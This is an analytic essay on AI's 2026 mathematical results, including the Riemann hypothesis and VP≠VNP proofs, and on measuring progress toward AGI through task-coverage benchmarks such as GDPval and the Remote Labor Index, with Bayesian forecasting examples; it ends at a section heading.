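In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition, and it later solved the last problem on which every AI had failed.

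According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, AI first solved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can ever reach infinite speed. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed with no outside force. That would be a stronger result, because the fluid's own motion would have to produce the infinite speed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest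 problems* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, says that people have not verified OpenAI's solution with the confidence they have in the Riemann proof.

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof came with a 199-page explanation written by AI.

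### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½, so they lie on the "critical line".

In August, three months before the proof, Anthropic's Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from just over 5/12 to just over 2/3. According to Anthropic's account, one person held a 54-hour conversation with a copy of Claude that coordinated other copies. The coordinator usually told each copy to try its argument on a similar object for which the hypothesis is false, since an argument that also worked there would have to be wrong. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest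 problem* commented that the main problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

In a four-page note, Alpöge dates the start of the work to 6 October. He built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Alpöge saw how two ideas might combine in a toy problem and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then supplied steps he had not foreseen. For a sum over the first X whole numbers, for example, it proposed a chain of √X transformations, so a sum over a million numbers needs a thousand. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered parts of the argument.

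Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core of the proof in fifteen steps. According to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, a central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties conflict. In the simplest case, a multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict of this kind to obtain the exponent ½.

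Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers exported the proof in an inert form, so that no malicious code could interfere, and ran it through several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Lean cannot check by itself whether a theorem means what its author claims. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that other tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

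On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one with about 300,000. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, and its length is a poor measure of how hard the problem was. Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), but some news reports still give it as fact.

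The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. It offers the same amount for each of six other problems, including Navier-Stokes. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that rigorous human understanding was still to come. Two expositions, written with a good deal of help from AI, run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, has since reduced the central argument to six pages.

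### The proofs about VP and VNP

Computers can quickly find the determinant of a large square grid of numbers. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that they have no comparably fast way to find its permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. If the conjecture is true, two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different.

Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP about six hours apart on the same day. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked its proof. Three independent programs have accepted the steps, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But if the Lean statements don't match the claims in the paper, the result could be a valid proof of the wrong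 theorem. The match is less certain than it is for Riemann because only AI readers had judged it, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out.

Few people expected a formal proof in the theory of computation so soon. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) said that hardly anyone had formalised the field's theorems in Lean, because the formal proofs are probably far longer than the human versions.

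### Solving problems and choosing them

People chose all the famous problems on this list, and had agreed on their importance long before AI could attempt them. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person also chose the approach. Alpöge had intended since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the New York Times that the pair were like a skilful jockey on a very fast horse (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

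Even slight steering can change a model's answer. In *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, Reeves describes a puzzle about a swimmer trying to leave a round lake before a runner on the shore can reach her. In late 2025, three leading models settled on a strategy that was good but not the best. They found the best one after he told them that a better one existed. Setting a FrontierMath problem gives the solver similar information, namely that an answer exists and that an expert could reach it.

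The August result is a small exception to the rule that people choose what to prove. A person asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude recognised that part of it was worth keeping and offered to write it up as a paper. Anthropic calls the theorem about 2/3 of the zeros an unintended by-product. Recognising its value took some judgement, but much less than deciding what a field should study for the next ten years.

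Mathematicians also create concepts, and it is unclear how much of this AI has done. Many had assumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new theory. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance he thought the full proof used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was conceptual and how much came from existing techniques.

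The results that specialists have had more time to study seem mostly to combine known ideas. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof of a bound above 2/3 based on two older papers, and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, says that an OpenAI proof starts where his own paper stopped and uses tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. Combining known ideas across fields can be extremely valuable, and perhaps no person can hold so many in mind at once. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, though, it is closer to algebra with existing concepts than to forming new ones.

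### Which grade of superhuman mathematics AI has reached

Arora's grade requires proving more theorems than humans have. If only theorems that mathematicians want count, people are still far ahead, because 722 manuscripts are few compared with the several million papers in the literature.

Reeves's grade requires a system to solve any one-page problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve. Astra's FrontierMath score is good evidence of reliability on hard problems with known answers, and the famous proofs show that AI can also solve problems nobody had been able to solve. But we also need a success rate on open problems, because a list of successes alone can't show that a system would solve the next problem somebody gives it. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would mean a success rate of 72% if its model had tried 1,000 problems, but only 0.7% if it had tried 100,000. In a trial that counted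 failures, an AI with a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, or about 3%. A larger budget might have raised that figure, and a team of Fields medallists might not have done better in the same time.

Hilton's grade requires a system to do in a couple of hours what would take a mathematician about ten years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on without AI for almost twelve years. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor at Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, though other mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages. If the proof holds up, Alpöge and Claude did in about six weeks what took Masullo almost twelve years, which makes them roughly a hundred times faster. Hilton's standard implies a system tens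 of thousands of times faster than a mathematician, with no expert steering it.

Siegel's grade covers essentially every part of mathematics, including research. AI remains below it for now because of the uncertainty about concepts and choice of problems. Nothing published suggests that AI has reached total mathematical superintelligence either. The November results may even bring us closer to a proof that such a superintelligence would have limits. Root.cz reports that Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

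By December 2026, AI could solve nearly all of a very hard set of problems with known answers, as well as some famous problems that no person had solved. It had not shown that it could reliably solve every problem the best mathematicians could.

### The same generation of systems on other work

Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that involve several software applications. The 56-point gap between this score and its 97.6% in mathematics doesn't measure how much better Astra is at mathematics than at office work, because each percentage depends on how hard the test's designers chose to make the tasks.

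A standard model of test scores makes this clearer. It assumes that

odds of success = ability ÷ difficulty

Astra's odds of success were about 41 to 1 on FrontierMath and 0.7 to 1 on AutomationBench. A system equally able in both areas would get these scores if the office tasks were about 58 times as difficult on the odds scale. The scores alone can't distinguish such a system from one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work.

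Only a handful of mathematicians could solve even one FrontierMath problem in their own field, while competent office workers could presumably do many of the AutomationBench tasks. If so, Astra is uneven by human standards, but measuring the gap would require people and machines to take both tests with the same tools and time.

Other popular tests have the same problem. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a computer desktop, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether it can complete jobs by typing commands. Scores from different versions of these tests may not be comparable. Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult academic questions from many fields, but about two-fifths of the original questions are mathematical, so a high score partly reflects the mathematical ability that FrontierMath already measures. Even one system's score on one test can change with the harness, as the two ARC-AGI-3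 results show.

Physics is a closer comparison. In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who works at OpenAI, used Astra to produce an 83-page theory of quantum gravity. VentureBeat reports that the theory remains unverified and contested. Astra may be as good at the algebra in that paper as at the algebra in a theorem, but Lean can't check whether a theory describes the universe. Hilton predicted this pattern for work that lacks easy, automatic checking.

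These scores bear on both senses of "AGI-complete". Solving FrontierMath doesn't *require* AGI if a system that fails more than half of a set of office tasks falls short of Reeves's remote-worker standard for AGI. The argument is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because the scores are Astra's and a version of Claude worked on that proof. Whether mathematics at this level *yields* AGI is still open, because the delay d had lasted only weeks or months by December.

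### What general-purpose models can't show

Astra and Claude learned from text and code of every kind, and their developers train them for many tasks besides mathematics. If such a model can also draft a contract, it may not have learned to do so from mathematics. The record also doesn't show what a system trained only on mathematics would lack, because nobody has built one that can do work of this standard.

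Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to a system that does mathematics and little else. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, and it worked on each olympiad problem by inventing and solving millions of similar ones. In 2024, it and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof cannot do unrelated work such as answering customers' emails, so a system can be strong at olympiad mathematics without having much other ability.

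The following year, DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, to see how a system not specialised in mathematics would do. The model solved five problems and reached gold. Eom Sang-il of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science explained that AlphaProof had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library before using it, whereas Deep Think could cite known results as a mathematician would. This may be one reason Deep Think did better. Since then, the most famous results have come from general-purpose models. That might mean that breadth helps with advanced mathematics, as Litt suspected, or only that developers have put most of their money into general models.

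Another complication is that Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof. He supplied the long-term plan and decided which approach was promising, and critics say AI lacks these abilities. The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have done if someone with no mathematical training had asked for it.

### Chess, Go, jokes and the Olympiad bet

People have mistaken hard tasks for tests of general intelligence before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. People thought Go required more intuition than chess, because players can search a much smaller share of its possible games. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was also a narrow system, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players.

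Explaining jokes seemed a better test, because it requires knowledge of language, people and everyday life. In 2022, Google's language model PaLM explained jokes that its developers had written for the purpose. PaLM was general in that people could ask it about anything, but it made elementary mistakes and could not have held a job. So a system can pass a supposed test of general intelligence by excelling at one task, as Deep Blue did, or by being mediocre at many, as PaLM was.

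Reeves explains AI's success at chess and Go by saying that AI will beat people at any task with sufficiently clear criteria for success. Formal mathematics fits that description well, and his December 2025 prediction that AI would beat people at mathematics too looks good a year later. But if clear criteria are the reason, success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well AI will do at work that lacks them.

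Researchers have also used mathematics to test theories of AI progress. In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, compared forecasts of an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave it a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. The gold-level results of July 2025 favoured Yudkowsky's forecast. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem by then below 4%, and neither Deep Think nor OpenAI's model solved the sixth problem.

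If the two forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, someone who had found both men equally credible should have moved from 50% to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky's forecast. That is a modest change, even though both men had thought the event unlikely. It should change opinions about their wider theories even less, because believing in gradual or sudden progress did not settle whether to expect olympiad gold by 2025.

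### How far a landmark proof should move a forecast

The same reasoning applies to the results of 2026. Let N be the claim that AGI is near, for example that a system will meet Reeves's remote-worker standard by the end of 2030, and let E be a landmark proof by AI in 2026. Bayes' rule gives the probability of N after the proof:

P(N | E) = P(E | N) · P(N) / [P(E | N) · P(N) + P(E | not N) · P(not N)]

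Suppose a forecaster gave N a probability of 30% before the proof, and thinks such a proof was 90% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely if it isn't. The result is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The answer depends on how often a forecaster thinks landmark proofs would appear in worlds where AGI is still far away.

| Chance of the proof if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast after the proof, starting from 30% |
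|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 15% | 10% | 39% |

Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof implies something like the fourth row. Understanding AI quotes him as calling it the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If almost nobody could imagine the proof without AI that is close to AGI, the update should be large. Understanding AI itself considers the opposite possibility, that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

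The second row seems more reasonable. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and PaLM all passed tests that people had linked to general intelligence, and none was AGI. In 2025, before the proof, Hilton described a world in which AI becomes vastly superhuman at mathematics years before it automates most jobs. A forecaster who took his argument seriously would not have thought the proof very unlikely without AGI.

The proof surprised people. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance of anyone solving another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year, and Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But surprise alone is not evidence that AGI is near. In the last row of the table, the proof is unlikely whether or not AGI is near, and the forecast rises only to 39% because the ratio of the two likelihoods is the same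 as in the second row.

A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Five independent results, each 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, would raise the probability that AGI is near from 30% to 76%. But the results of 2026 come from a few closely related models, and each made the next less surprising. After the proofs of September and October, the Riemann proof might have been 50% likely if AGI is near and 45% likely if it isn't, which would raise a probability of 39% only to 42%. Someone who first wrote down 30% in December 2026 has probably taken the proofs into account already, and shouldn't update on them again.

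Weak results outside mathematics also count as evidence. If an AutomationBench score as low as Astra's was 50% likely with AGI near and 80% likely otherwise, it would lower the probability that AGI is near from 39% to 29%. These two likelihoods are invented. Realistic ones would depend on facts about the test that a forecaster should look up first, such as how well people do on it.

The proofs should change some other forecasts much more. One is that training against automatic checks can make AI better than the best people in most fields that have such checks, including much of programming. Someone who gave this claim a 50% probability before the 2026 results, and who thinks those results were 90% likely if it is true and 20% likely if it is false, should now give it about 82%.

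## Defining AGI by the share of tasks a system can do

Mathematics is only one of thousands of kinds of work, so it may be too narrow a test of AGI. A broader test is to list many kinds of work and measure the share that a system can do, called its *task coverage*. Brockman's estimate that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI sounds like a measure of task coverage, but nobody can check it without a list of tasks.

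### How to calculate coverage

Coverage is a weighted sum:

C = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ, summed over every task i on the list

The weight wᵢ is the importance of task i, and the weights add up to 1. The value of dᵢ is 1 if the system does the task and 0 if it doesn't. To decide which, whoever writes the list has to set a standard of quality, the share of attempts that must reach it, and the most an attempt may cost. A definition of AGI also needs a pass mark for C. Some surveys of AI researchers ask about every task, while Tom Davidson's takeoff model uses marks of 20% and 100%.

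Suppose a small medical practice employs three people, and someone tests an AI system on their ten tasks. The invented amounts below show how much of each salary pays for each task.

| Job | Tasks the system does | Task it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist, $40,000 | Bookings ($12,000), routine calls ($10,000), reminders ($6,000) | Helping patients who arrive in distress ($12,000) |
| Bookkeeper, $60,000 | Invoices ($14,000), monthly accounts ($12,000), tax forms ($14,000) | Settling disputes with insurers ($20,000) |
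| Part-time doctor, $100,000 | Writing up notes ($12,000) | Examining and treating patients ($88,000) |

The system does seven of the ten tasks, so its coverage is 70% if every task counts equally. Those seven tasks account for $80,000 of a $200,000 wage bill, so the system's coverage weighted by wages is 40%. It can't do every task in any one job, so its coverage by complete jobs is zero.

A simple count is easy to manipulate. If "examining and treating patients" were split into six tasks, the system's coverage would fall to 7 of 15 tasks, or 47%, although the system was the same. Wage weights avoid this problem, but they change once people start using the system. If the practice replaced $80,000 of labour with software costing $2,000 a year, the seven tasks would make up less than 2% of the practice's new costs. Forecasters who use wage weights should therefore specify which year's wages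 they are using.

The required reliability matters most for long tasks. If a task has twenty independent steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This system can do tasks of up to 13 steps if it has to succeed in half of its attempts, but only up to two steps if it has to succeed in 90% of them. Real steps are rarely independent, since a system may notice a mistake and go back, or carry one misunderstanding through every later step.

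### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI framework, which classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). Generality is therefore a measure of coverage that uses a human percentile as the standard of quality.

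*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines a "Competent" general system as one that matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. On this scale, the general systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scale in which a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

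The grid makes it easy to say how AlphaGo differs from a mediocre chatbot, but it helps much less in deciding whether Astra is a Competent AGI. "Most tasks" is not an exact threshold, and the answer also depends on which tasks people list. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the framework has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and propose five. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, says that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Without those comparisons, nobody can say which percentile a system has reached on most of the listed tasks.

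### Ten abilities, or ten tasks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed proposal. Its co-authors include Szegedy, who expected mathematics to lead to general reasoning, and Marcus, who doubts that it does. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it assigns a weight of 10% to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

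| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

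Under this definition, superhuman mathematics is far from sufficient for AGI. The mathematics component covers arithmetic through calculus, and GPT-5 already received full marks on it. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would earn no more points for mathematics than GPT-5 did, and if it could do nothing but mathematics, it would score 10% overall.

The paper scores only these two models. Its tests are task descriptions with examples, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may give different scores. A forecast of when some system will reach 90% therefore has to specify the grader.

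Marcus's earlier test with Miles Brundage is simpler and requires a system to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. One of the ten is turning written proofs into formal ones, so mathematics counts for about a tenth here too. The AGI Society notes that Marcus pointed to these criteria in his reply to Huang's announcement.

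Requiring eight of the ten tasks instead of all ten allows for some unevenness, and it can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives each task an 80% chance of being done by the deadline and treats the ten as independent. The chance of at least eight successes is then 68%, while the chance of all ten is only 11%. But if all ten depend on a single advance, so that they succeed or fail together, both chances are 80%. A forecaster who estimates the tasks one by one therefore also has to estimate how far they depend on the same advances.

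### GDPval

Two research groups have built coverage tests from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which has the same name. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and within those they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. This gave them 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

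OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. To grade them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by an AI and a human professional, taking more than an hour over each comparison. Some may have guessed which was the AI's anyway, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

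A win rate of 74% doesn't mean that a system can do 74% of the tasks. A system as good as the experts at every task would win about half the time, but so would one that beat them on half the tasks and produced unusable work on the rest. To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons, and at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use. Its coverage is therefore 39% if it has to beat an expert, and roughly 80% or more if its work only has to be usable.

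The cost condition also changes the picture. An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. But somebody has to check the result, which took 109 minutes. If an expert checks the AI's attempt and redoes the whole task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

A model 90 times as fast as a person therefore cuts the expert's working time by only 11%. On these figures, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons to save any time. GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have slowed its users down.

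### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and data analysis. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects took people 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

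Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work fails, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The three evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, which may be too little once the AI's work is nearly good enough.

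At the launch in October 2025, Manus scored highest, completing six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so its coverage by value was 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 projects when the American government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6%. The leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the model at 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.33%. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would put the model's success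 rate on such work between about 11% and 20%.

Some of this rise came from giving systems more time, money and tools. At first, they had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts. If Fable 5 used its whole budget on a project for which the freelancer charged less than $150, it would cost more than the freelancer did. The headline score still counts such a project as automated, but Mazeika and colleagues also publish a separate measure that counts only savings.

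### Why the two tests disagree

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. The difference in effort can't explain a gap of that size.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly projects that freelancers had already sold |
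| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least as good? |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains why models fail. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as the time a person needed increased, and if anything rose slightly. Every model failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while models finished some coding jobs in minutes that take people hours. These Remote Labor Index results don't fit the simple picture of a task as twenty equally risky steps.

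The kind of output probably matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The selection of tasks widens the gap. The index includes only work that an evaluator can inspect in a web viewer, so it leaves out back-end programming, which models do well. The early tests also ran on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard design software don't work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits language models. Neither score is an estimate of the share of all computer work that AI can do.

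A newer result suggests that coverage doesn't always rise with mathematical ability. On its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra's work would be preferred about 44% of the time. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, so it may have been less thorough rather than less able. On its own version of another office test, AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 69%, well above the 41.4% from OpenAI used in the earlier comparison with FrontierMath.

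### Who writes the list, and when it changes

OpenAI created GDPval and sells some of the models it tests, which is a conflict of interest. But a rival's model scored highest in the first round, so any bias was too weak to put OpenAI on top. A test's creators can also push scores down. Mercor built APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, and revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. The best score on the test in February 2026 was 30%. Because Mercor deliberately picked the parts of the work that were hard for AI, that score doesn't measure the share of a banker's work that AI could do.

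An author also has to decide whether to freeze the list of tasks. A frozen list makes scores from different years comparable, and Mazeika and colleagues use one for the same reason that economists price a fixed basket of goods. But work changes. More than half of American workers farmed in 1850, and as machines took over farm tasks, people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Today's farm machines can together do a very large share of the tasks on an 1850 list, though none of them is a general intelligence.

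A growing list would follow them. Suppose a system does 90% of today's work by wages, new tasks replace 5% of the remaining old work each year, and the system can do half of the new ones. After ten years, about 60% of the original work is left, and coverage is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

The same system still scores 90% on the frozen list. A growing list can also make AGI impossible to reach by definition, since new jobs tend to appear where machines are weakest. A machine that learned each new job within a year might always be a few points short of 100%.

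Mazeika and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier machines in this respect. The electronic calculator took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. A system that did all current remote work, without having merely adapted to the test, would probably have enough general skill to learn new work as it appeared. That seems right, but a frozen list of tasks can't show whether a system has merely adapted to the test. It would be better to keep the frozen list and add a second score for tasks that first appeared after the system's training ended.

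### Averages and minimums

GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories, so it would forget by the next day what its employer had explained. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a future system could score 90% and still have this "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of the total alone. They also warn that developers can hide such a weakness, for example by giving a model a very long record of earlier conversations to reread, which takes a lot of computation and fails over weeks of work.

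A stricter rule would use the lowest score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for each family is its worst result there. But if only the lowest score counts, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, which hides two years of large improvements. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, but zero on the part of that category that tests whether a system can infer an unstated rule from feedback.

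Many people would fail a strict minimum as well. Someone who is tone-deaf can't do the musical tasks, but any sensible definition would still count that person as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension they test, which is a higher standard than having a degree. A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold for each ability, well below full marks. With a threshold of 7 out of 10, GPT-4 passed one of the ten abilities and GPT-5 passed four.

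### Work that the lists leave out

None of these tests requires physical work. Levels of AGI treats physical skill as making a system more general but doesn't require it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. That is a defensible choice for a definition of intelligence, but it means the result isn't a share of all work. If physical tasks accounted for half of all wages, a system that could do 80% of the rest but nothing physical would cover 40% of the total.

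Tacit work is harder to deal with, because people often leave it out of job descriptions without noticing. The receptionist at the medical practice may see that a patient in the waiting room has turned grey and fetch the doctor, though no task list includes "noticing emergencies". GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, contact with other people or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham add that both tests provide all the necessary information at the start, while an office worker has to find it among many files, systems and colleagues.

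Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of this effect by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The expert graders thought 89% of the original tasks were about as clear as real instructions. But somebody usually has to find out what the customer wants before anyone can write a clear instruction.

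GDPval also samples a small part of the work described in O*NET, the American government's database of what people do in each occupation. The 220 published GDPval tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14%, though they cover 71% of O*NET's broader skills. The higher figure is reassuring if a system that can do one task can usually do others that use the same skills, but that may not hold if AI abilities are jagged.

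### Training to the test

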